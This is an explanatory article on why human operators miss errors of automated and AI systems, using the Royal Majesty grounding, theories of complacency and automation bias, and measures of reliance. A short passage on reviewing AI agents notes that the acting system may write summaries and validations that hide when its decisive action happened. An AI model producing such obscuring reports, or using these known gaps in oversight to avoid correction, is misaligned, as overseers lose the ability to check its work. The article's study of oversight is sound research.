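# Why human operators miss the errors of automated and AI systems

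## The operator's task and the ways it fails

Ships, airliners, chemical plants and, more recently, AI systems that write code or sort medical scans usually have an operator, a person responsible for watching the automated system and correcting or stopping it when needed. An automation error is a wrong output or action by the system, or a failure to act or warn. Operators often overlook these errors, notice them too late, or act on them as if the system were right.

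The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a clear example. Its satellite navigation (GPS) had worked reliably for three and a half years when the ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Within an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, and the autopilot steered by those estimates without correcting for wind or current. The officers on watch noticed nothing until the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, some 34 hours out of port and about 17 miles from where they thought it was. No one was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is detailed enough to show how each chance to intervene was missed.

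### Four steps, each of which can fail

To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to step in, and act while acting still helps. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the oversight of AI systems similarly, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They add that oversight succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects and correctly interprets them. The overseer must also be able to act, and an effective action must exist.

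The Royal Majesty's officers had little to notice at first. The GPS receiver's alarm was a series of wristwatch-like chirps lasting one second in total. After that, the only sign was two small abbreviations, DR and SOL, on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer sat. A second alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoned position and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same speed and compass inputs, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers did, however, plot the ship's position by hand every hour, reading the coordinates from the same screen that displayed the abbreviations. They all knew what the abbreviations meant but testified that they had not seen them.

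Diagnosis failed on the second evening. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. He took it for that buoy, but it was probably a different one, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

The second officer, who took over the watch from him, had better evidence but did not act on it. He never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. Some operators notice a problem but don't act because they lack the authority to intervene or expect to be penalized for a false alarm. Others have stopped caring. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists sustained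 motivation, along with understanding and control, among the things an overseer needs.

The ship veered about five minutes before the grounding. The second officer switched to manual steering, and the master ran to the bridge and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship struck before the helmsman could respond. Sometimes only this last step, acting in time, fails. When the autopilot of the vessel Sage Catherine Lane failed in a channel entrance, the captain had left the wheelhouse, and the NTSB found that this left too little time to respond.

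### Names for the failures

An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker did not mark it. A *commission error* is acting on the system's wrong output, as when the writer accepts the checker's "correction" of a correctly spelled surname.

Two other terms describe how the operator treated the evidence. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than the risk of its failing warrants, as when a driver stops glancing over their shoulder because the blind-spot light has always come on when a car was there. *Automation bias* is giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies, as when a driver follows the navigation app past a road-closed sign. The Royal Majesty's officers showed signs of both. They had a second, independent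 position receiver, a radio-based Loran-C set, but did not consistently use it to check the GPS. The second officer also trusted the electronic map over what his lookouts could see. Calling someone complacent requires a judgement about how much checking the risk warranted, and after an accident almost any amount seems too little.

An *automation surprise* occurs when the operator discovers that the system is doing something other than expected. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, describe the typical reaction as "What is it doing now?" For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control follows a slow lorry, turns onto an exit ramp, and feels the car accelerate towards the bend because the lane ahead is suddenly clear. The surprise comes only when the operator notices. The Royal Majesty's GPS changed how it worked on the first afternoon, but the officers'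 surprise came a day and a half later.

An operator is *out of the loop* after losing track of what a system is doing, or losing the skill to take over, because the system does the work. An everyday example is someone who has followed a phone's directions around a city for a year and cannot find the way home when the battery dies. An operator who is out of the loop has lost at least some *situation awareness*, which is knowledge of the current state of the system and its surroundings and of how both are likely to change. Some writing on military AI uses "out-of-the-loop" in a different sense. *Principles into Practice* applies it to systems that run with no human involvement.

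### Trust and reliance

Too much trust in machines does not fully explain these failures. *Over-trust* is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is, whereas *over-reliance* is the behaviour of depending on it where it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* because trust is only one influence on reliance. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

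People can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because AI was easy to reach and let them ask questions anonymously. Interviews like these can show that this happens, but not how often.

A missed error does not prove that the operator trusted the system too much. The cue may have been invisible, or the operator may have had no time to check or been asleep. National Fisherman reports that the captain of the fishing vessel Eileen Rita had slept 8 hours in three short stretches between 9 and 11 April, and dozed off about ten minutes before the vessel ran aground.

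The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause of the Royal Majesty grounding, alongside poor training and poor design. But the officers were nearly right to believe that the GPS was very reliable. They were more clearly wrong about the position alarm, which they expected to warn them of bad GPS data but which could not detect this kind of failure. An investigator who asked only whether they trusted "the automation" would have missed this difference.

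### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process industries such as chemicals and steel, makes the best-known argument that watching more diligently is not enough. It argues first that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left to monitor the automation and to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means the rare, hard cases.

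Automation also takes away the practice operators need for taking over. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After long periods of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

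Operators who rarely control a process also know less about it, because people recall most easily what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time.

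Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Royal Majesty's officers did almost exactly that with their hourly plots. If the computer is there because it decides better than a person can, the person has no good basis for judging its decisions, and Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

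The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that no one has anticipated.

This is an argument with examples, and some parts are stronger than others. The half-hour limit comes from tasks that involve far less activity than work on a ship's bridge. The claim about fading skill fits the Royal Majesty poorly, since the master had 32 years at sea and comparing two position readings requires no unusual skill. The crew lacked experience of the system going wrong. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line reported that the second officer had learned the system by reading the manuals, watching colleagues, and using it under supervision in routine conditions. He had probably met very few malfunctions.

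Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that long use of agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, though this is a position paper and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. They also point out that the user of an agent has to supervise it while trying to get a job done, a combination that plant operators rarely faced.

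### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

How an operator fails depends partly on the form of supervision. An operator may have to approve each action before it happens, monitor the system and stop it if necessary, or review the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one large company. They found that the developers also did a good deal of oversight before an agent started, by setting limits and planning the work with it.

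Even when an agent can do nothing without the operator's consent, this control is only as good as the operator's understanding of the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects, so a user who approved a routine-looking script also approved whatever code was inside. A person who approves such a prompt makes a commission error, possibly without having any view about the agent's reliability.

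Monitoring spares the operator from repeated approval requests, but the operator must then notice errors unprompted and in time, as on a ship's bridge. Users still seem to move towards monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise the agent more than they have lost interest, although the number of interruptions does not show how many errors they missed.

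An operator who reviews finished work is free of the time pressure, but the harm may already be done. The reviewer also depends on the record of what the system did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a summary can hide when the decisive action happened, and that the system that acted may also have written the explanation and validation. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, so they relied on a second automated check instead of their own.

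### Rejecting what is right

Making operators more suspicious does not necessarily solve the problem of accepting too much, because operators can also err by rejecting correct output or refusing to use a system that would have helped. This is called under-reliance, or disuse, and Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to causes such as distrust after past errors and overconfidence in one's own ability. When the system is an algorithm that gives advice, researchers call the tendency algorithm aversion.

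Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 are wrong, a failure prevalence (the share of cases in which the system is wrong) of 1 percent. An operator who becomes warier but no better at telling good output from bad, and who rejects one output in ten at random, will on average reject 99 correct outputs, catch one error and miss the other nine. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That requires an ability to tell right from wrong output, which general distrust does not provide.

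Bainbridge described an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

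## Theories of why people miss rare errors

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why operators miss the errors of a system that is usually right. The operator may have been paying attention to something else, seen the signs but fitted them into a mistaken picture of events, trusted the system more than it deserved, or thought checking was not worth the effort. Each explanation fits some part of the Royal Majesty grounding, and all of them can be true of the same person. Separating them still helps because they call for different remedies: lighter workloads, training in how the system fails, better information about its reliability, or easier checks.

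### Attention and competing tasks

Until 2010, researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias as separate problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model based on attention. Operators usually have other work besides watching the system, and these tasks compete for their attention. As long as the system makes no visible errors, operators pay less and less attention to it, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. Because nothing bad happens, the habit strengthens, which psychologists call learned carelessness. When the system does fail, the operator is not looking at the relevant reading, or looks at it without taking it in.

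If this model is right, operators should miss errors often when they are busy and rarely when watching the system is their only job. Parasuraman and Manzey did find complacency under multiple-task load. The model differs from Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch a display on which little happens for long, even with nothing else to do. It also implies that misses become more likely the longer the system runs without an error, and that noticing even one failure can bring attention back.

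Operators' attention could drift through learning alone, without any belief about the system. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated an operator with a network of simple units that learn from experience. The simulation reproduced both the basic decline in monitoring and the improvement that comes from occasionally handing control back to the operator. People may, however, develop the same behaviour in another way.

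### Cues that fit the wrong picture

The Royal Majesty's chief officer was paying attention when he apparently mistook one buoy for another. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, describe this kind of mistake using the idea of a *frame*, a person's current understanding of the situation. The frame determines what the person looks for and what each new cue seems to mean. It also shapes how the person interprets the events that result from their actions.

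A surprise occurs when an observation no longer fits a person's frame, and the person then has to adjust the frame or find another. People often explain the odd observation away instead, which researchers call fixation. Experts do better partly because they recognise which cues should make them doubt a frame. Rankin and colleagues object to the phrase "loss of situation awareness" because it suggests that the operator was inattentive, when the operator may have been searching actively, guided by the wrong expectation.

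On this account, whether an operator catches an error depends on how strongly its signs conflict with what the operator expects at that moment. An operator can look directly at a cue and misread it, then hold on to that misreading through a long series of small discrepancies before suddenly abandoning it. Rankin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Casner and others in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context. A lack of skill or effort does not easily explain this difference.

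Their evidence comes from interviews in which 20 airline pilots described 48 surprises. They treated these accounts as approximate and used them to form hypotheses, so the interviews illustrate the model but don't test it. The model also risks circularity, because an investigator can always say afterwards that a missed cue fitted the operator's frame. The model makes a prediction only when someone establishes what the operator expected before the error appeared.

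### Trust that does not match the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance depends on trust, but also on factors such as self-confidence and time pressure. Safety depends on how well trust matches what the system can do, and the paper describes three ways the match can be poor.

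*Calibration* is whether the overall level of trust is right. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. An operator has poor resolution if they trust a system that is right 90 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. The Royal Majesty's officers had poor specificity because they extended their well-earned trust in GPS to the position alarm.

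Trust also changes slowly. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators' trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the repair. An equation that included this delay accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. The delay is dangerous when a system's reliability changes quickly, as it did on the Royal Majesty when the antenna cable came loose.

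Trust can also reinforce itself. Operators check a trusted system less, so they see fewer of its faults, and their trust keeps growing even if the faults continue. Distrust can work the same way, because people who stop using a system get little chance to see it improve.

In one study, people who were more inclined to trust automation missed fewer errors, contrary to what one would expect. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that participants with high scores on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 percent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while those with low scores caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See, who report this result, suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. A simpler reading is that a person's general attitude to automation doesn't predict well how they will watch a particular machine. The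 better test of the trust account is whether operators check more after they learn a system's true error rate.

### Checking as a cost

An operator who trusts a system exactly as much as it deserves may still leave it unchecked, because checking takes time. A check is worth making only if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the time or money the check takes, in the same units as L. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors, and each error found saves 600 minutes. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 = 9.6 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes it takes. If 1 percent are wrong, it saves only 4.8 minutes, so an operator is right to stop checking, even though they will then miss every error.

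Economists study similar trade-offs as rational inattention, which *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) traces to Sims's model of costly information processing. People seem to respond to these trade-offs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments from 2023 in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

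The inequality treats checking as all or nothing, but operators can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI system's draft for a possible mistake. If the draft contains one, finding it takes 5 minutes on average and saves 590 minutes. The longer the worker searches without finding a mistake, the less likely it is that the draft contains one. The worker should stop once that probability falls to 5/590, or about 0.85 percent, because each further minute of searching would then save less than a minute on average.

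The stopping point depends only on the costs. The worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and for about 4 minutes if 2 percent are wrong. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an undetected mistake. Until the system is so good that checking stops altogether, improving it saves time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through.

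In this model, over-trust does harm because the worker decides how much to check using an error rate that is too low. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong but the worker believes only 1 percent are. The worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many mistakes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with them. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which checked far less and missed more when its instructions understated the error rate, but this is not evidence about people. The exact figures depend on an assumption about how searching works, but the general result that over-trust makes work faster and worse does not.

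The loss L may also fall on someone other than the operator. A reviewer who is paid by the hour and rarely hears about missed errors has little personal reason to look hard, even if the employer or customer could lose a lot. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system becomes more accurate.

### What an ideal observer would miss

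After checking an output, an operator often has only a feeling that something is wrong, and must decide how strong that feeling has to be to reject the output. Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse this decision.

Suppose each output gives the operator an impression of how wrong it is, represented by a number x. The average of x is 0 for correct outputs and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for wrong ones. In both cases, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. So d′, which is unrelated to the d in the checking inequality, measures how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. When d′ is 0, the operator is guessing, and when it is 2, the two curves are mostly separate but still overlap.

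The operator should reject an output when accepting it has the higher expected cost. That depends on the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely this impression would be if the output were wrong than if it were correct. It also depends on p, the failure prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is wrong are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Rejecting is therefore the better choice when the evidence is stronger than

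β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

A false alarm here is the rejection of a correct output. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the last fraction is 1 and β = (1 − p)/p. The operator should reject any output whose impression x is above d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

When half of all outputs are wrong, β is 1 and the cut-off is x = 1. An ideal observer with d′ = 2 then catches 84 percent of the errors. When 1 percent are wrong, β is 99 and the cut-off rises to about 3.3. Few wrong outputs exceed that cut-off, so the same observer catches about 10 percent of them.

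| Failure prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | β | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

This observer never gets tired or distracted and knows exactly how often the system fails. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the observer misses about 90 errors and rejects about 5 correct outputs, or about 95 mistakes in total. Accepting every output unread would result in 100 mistakes. If the observer kept the cut-off that suited a prevalence of 50 percent, it would catch 84 errors but reject nearly 1,600 correct outputs.

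Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic for a ship or a cancer scan. If a miss is ten times as bad, the observer should catch 44 percent of the errors. If it is 99 times as bad, it cancels the effect of low prevalence and the figure returns to 84 percent, but false alarms increase again too. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the errors must be easier to recognise. With a d′ of 3, the ideal observer catches about 49 percent at a prevalence of 1 percent, even when the two mistakes are equally bad.

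### Lapse or sensible policy

If even an ideal operator misses most rare errors in some conditions, a miss does not show that the operator was complacent or did anything else wrong. Moray and Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that apparent complacency may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty.

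Lee and See mention Moray's alternative explanation of imperfect monitoring, which is that operators may be balancing the time and effort of checking against the chance of a failure about as well as anyone could. Any schedule short of constant watching will miss something, so nobody can diagnose complacency without first working out how much checking the risk warrants.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They calculated the best way for an operator to divide attention in a flight simulation and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. Participants with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the ideal, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. In the model, the best strategy was the same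 however reliable the automation was, but the checking inequality implies that a more reliable system deserves less checking. Whether operators are judged complacent can therefore depend on which model of optimal behaviour the researcher chooses.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that the diagnosis needs a standard of optimal attention, but reply that researchers can specify one. In a fault-finding task, for example, a researcher can list the readings that would confirm or refute the system's diagnosis and count how many the operator consulted. This only partly answers the logical objection, because such a list does not show that a full check was worth making every time. Their model answers the moral objection fairly well because it does not require blaming operators, whose attention can shift without any decision on their part.

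A rough calculation is enough to show that it was a poor policy for the Royal Majesty's officers not to compare the GPS regularly with their independent Loran-C receiver. Checking every hour for the three and a half years in which the GPS worked well would have meant about 30,000 comparisons and, at one minute each, 510 hours of work. Even at $100 an hour, that would have cost about $51,000, while the accident cost $7 million. Hindsight exaggerates the value of checking, but the comparisons would have paid for themselves even if only one ship in a hundred had an accident like this. The calculation does not show whether the officers' attention, trust or understanding of the equipment was to blame.

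Operators can also follow a policy that seems sensible but relies on bad information. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, in which railway workers walked back along a line that was open to trains. They had done so safely earlier that day and assumed it would be safe again. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but a more precise explanation is that they had estimated the risk from one safe walk. This differs from knowing the risk and accepting it. Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, recommends replacing the word "complacency" with this distinction between perceiving a risk and tolerating it.

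Operators need to make many checks to learn how often a rare error occurs. In Lijo's example, a worker would need 352 fully checked drafts in a row without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. Few operators have a record that long. Once they stop checking they learn even less, so a policy that was sensible when they adopted it can become a bad one without their finding out. People may also never have adopted a policy. The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) mostly adjusted their oversight of AI to the perceived stakes, but some had relaxed it without noticing at the time.

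### Telling the accounts apart

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, identified where the attention and sensemaking models make different predictions. They argue that if operators miss things through inattention and over-trust, a surprise should sharply lower their trust, and alarms or colleagues should often reveal the problem. If operators have the wrong frame, the cause should be gaps in their knowledge of the automation, their trust may not change, and they should tend to notice the mismatch themselves. Their survey of pilots favoured sensemaking. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, since an operator whose attention has wandered may also look back at the right moment and notice the problem unaided.

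Raising the reward for each error caught, while keeping the workload the same, helps to show whether operators miss errors because their attention slips involuntarily or because they are economising on effort. Operators who were economising should check more and catch more errors, improving more than those whose attention slips. Giving operators a second task does not separate the two explanations, because both predict more missed errors. Operators who are economising should also check less in that case, since every minute of checking now takes time from other work.

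Telling operators the true error rate should help those who over-trust the system, but it should do little for those with the wrong frame, who need to know what a failure looks like more than how often one happens. If eye-tracking shows that operators never looked at the cue, they may have been distracted, too trusting or saving effort. If they looked at the cue but still missed the error, they either did not take the cue in or misread it. Asking them what they saw can sometimes show which.

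False alarms also help show why operators miss errors. Suppose two operators with d′ = 2 each catch only 10 percent of errors. The first examines every output but, like the ideal observer at a prevalence of 1 percent, demands very strong evidence before rejecting one, and so rejects about one correct output in 2,000. The second ignores nearly nine outputs in ten and judges the rest by the cut-off that catches 84 percent of errors, and so rejects about one correct output in 55. A study that counts only missed errors would not distinguish the two operators.

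## How over-trust and automation surprise are measured

An error that an operator overlooks usually leaves no record unless it causes harm, so researchers create errors themselves. They then know exactly when the system was wrong and what it displayed, and can record whether the person noticed, how long that took and what they did about it.

### A failure after a run of correct output

In the classic design, participants do several jobs at once in a simulated cockpit or control room. The automation works correctly until they are used to it, then fails without warning. The *detection rate* is the share of failures that participants notice. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and doing a tracking task by hand. The extra jobs compete for participants' attention, which is the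 condition under which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) compared detection of failures early and late in a 30-minute session. Researchers can also compare participants who use automation with others who do the same work without it.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* used a control group to separate two causes of poor performance. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process with an aid that was right several times in a row, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants who lost the aid were slower and somewhat less accurate than the control group. They had no bad advice to follow, which suggests that they had stopped keeping track of the process. Wrong advice reduced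 accuracy much more, and the difference between participants who received it and those who lost the aid measures automation bias.

Researchers also record the *detection delay*, the time between the failure and the person's response. In an early autopilot experiment that MITRE reviews, pilots without a caution light took an average of 15.68 seconds to notice a passive failure, in which the autopilot stops correcting the aircraft, and 7.15 seconds to notice when it gradually steered the aircraft off course. An average delay leaves out everyone who never noticed. If six people out of ten notice after 10 seconds and four never do, the average is 10 seconds, the same as if all ten had noticed after 10 seconds. A better measure is the share of people who had noticed after 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on.

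Pilots who notice a failure can still misdiagnose it or respond incorrectly. In a 1968 study in the same review, some pilots misidentified the axis on which the autopilot had failed, or switched off the wrong axis.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

In other experiments, participants judge a series of cases, such as whether hotel reviews are fake, with advice from a system that is sometimes wrong. The advice appears either with the case or after the participant has given a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the advice, four showed it straight away, and some did both.

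Asking people for an answer before they see the advice shows whether the advice changed their minds. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who gives the same wrong answer as the system was misled or would have made the mistake alone. But people who have already thought about a case may stick to their first answer, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. These experiments may so understate how often people follow wrong advice from systems that display it immediately. A separate group that judges the same cases without advice can show how many extra errors the advice causes, though not which individuals it misled.

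Researchers test whether people treat machines differently from other people by showing everyone the same advice but telling some participants that it comes from an AI system and others that it comes from a human. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the two sources in a survey of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets answered a target identification question, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer.

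If participants follow the advice more often when it carries the AI label, the label has influenced them. They may have good reason to think that algorithms are better at the task, so this influence is not necessarily bias. The difference also doesn't show that either group followed the advice too often, because that depends on how often the advice was right.

### Sudden takeovers

Researchers can also switch off part of the automation or feed it bad data, so that the person has to take control. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, Dill, Young and colleagues did both with 11 airline crews in a NASA simulator. In one scenario, the auto-throttle, which controls the aircraft's speed, disconnected during a turn. The displays showed this, but the researchers had silenced the warning tone. In another, the instrument that measures height above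 the ground failed at about 1,600 feet, and the automation reduced the engines to idle.

Researchers can time each step of a takeover separately, because a single overall delay does not show whether a crew noticed the failure late or noticed it early but did not know what to do. Dill and colleagues recorded how long each pilot took to look at the display of the automation's current mode, how long the look lasted, and when the crew disconnected the automation. After the height failure, the monitoring pilot went more than 18 seconds without looking at that display in five of the flights, and several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation.

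The meaning of a response delay depends heavily on whether an alarm sounds. Driving researchers often sound one when an automated car hands back control, and the delay then measures how quickly the driver can resume driving. In a silent failure, the delay also includes the time it takes to notice the problem.

### Scoring 100 cases

Suppose a worker checks 100 machines, some of them faulty. The worker first decides alone whether each machine is faulty, then sees an AI system's verdict, and then gives a final answer. The worker's first answer is right for 70 machines, and the system's verdict is right for 80.

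| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All cases | | 100 | 81 | 19 |

The worker ends up agreeing with the system in 89 cases. Researchers call this figure the agreement fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Here it is 19 out of 30, or 63 percent. Neither figure depends on whether the advice was right, so neither can show over-reliance.

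Suppose the system makes 20 errors, missing 12 real faults and flagging 8 that do not exist. If the worker also misses 9 of the 12 real faults and accepts 5 of the 8 false ones, the omission rate is 9/12, or 75 percent, and the commission rate is 5/8, or 63 percent. The worker's final answer is right in the other 6 cases, so the detection rate is 6/20, or 30 percent.

These rates make the advice look more harmful than it was. The worker's final answer was wrong in 14 of the 20 cases, but the worker had already been wrong in 10 of those 14, so the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one only four times. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the person and the system agree from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest.

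*Relative AI reliance* = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right

*Relative self-reliance* = cases where the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice / all cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong

The worker's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75 percent, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60 percent. Someone who always followed the advice would score 100 percent on AI reliance and 0 percent on self-reliance, and someone who never followed it would score the reverse. Someone who judged the advice perfectly would score 100 percent on both.

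The worker correctly overrules the system 6 times and wrongly overrules it 5 times, so together they get 81 cases right, one more than the system would alone. If the worker had correctly overruled it only 4 times, it would have been better to let the system decide every case.

The two ratios need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who received advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72 percent, which the researchers interpret as an ability to recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 30 percent, meaning that they switched to right advice in 30 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for wrong advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds. Participants who received explanations switched to right advice in 39 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 31 percent,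 so they told the two apart slightly better, although the statistical evidence for an improvement is weak.

A single overall score can hide over-trust, because when most advice is right, people can improve their score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet participants overruled wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

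### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates a distance at 200 km, is advised that it is 300 km, and settles on 230 km, they have given the advice a weight of 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

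*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

Whether a given weight on advice is over-reliance depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. If their errors are independent, with typical sizes s for the person and a for the adviser, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is s²/(s² + a²). That is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's. A weight of 0.7 would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

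### Trust questionnaires

Over-trust is a belief, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. The four ratings were highly consistent with one another, which suggests that the statements measure the same attitude but doesn't show that this attitude affects what people do.

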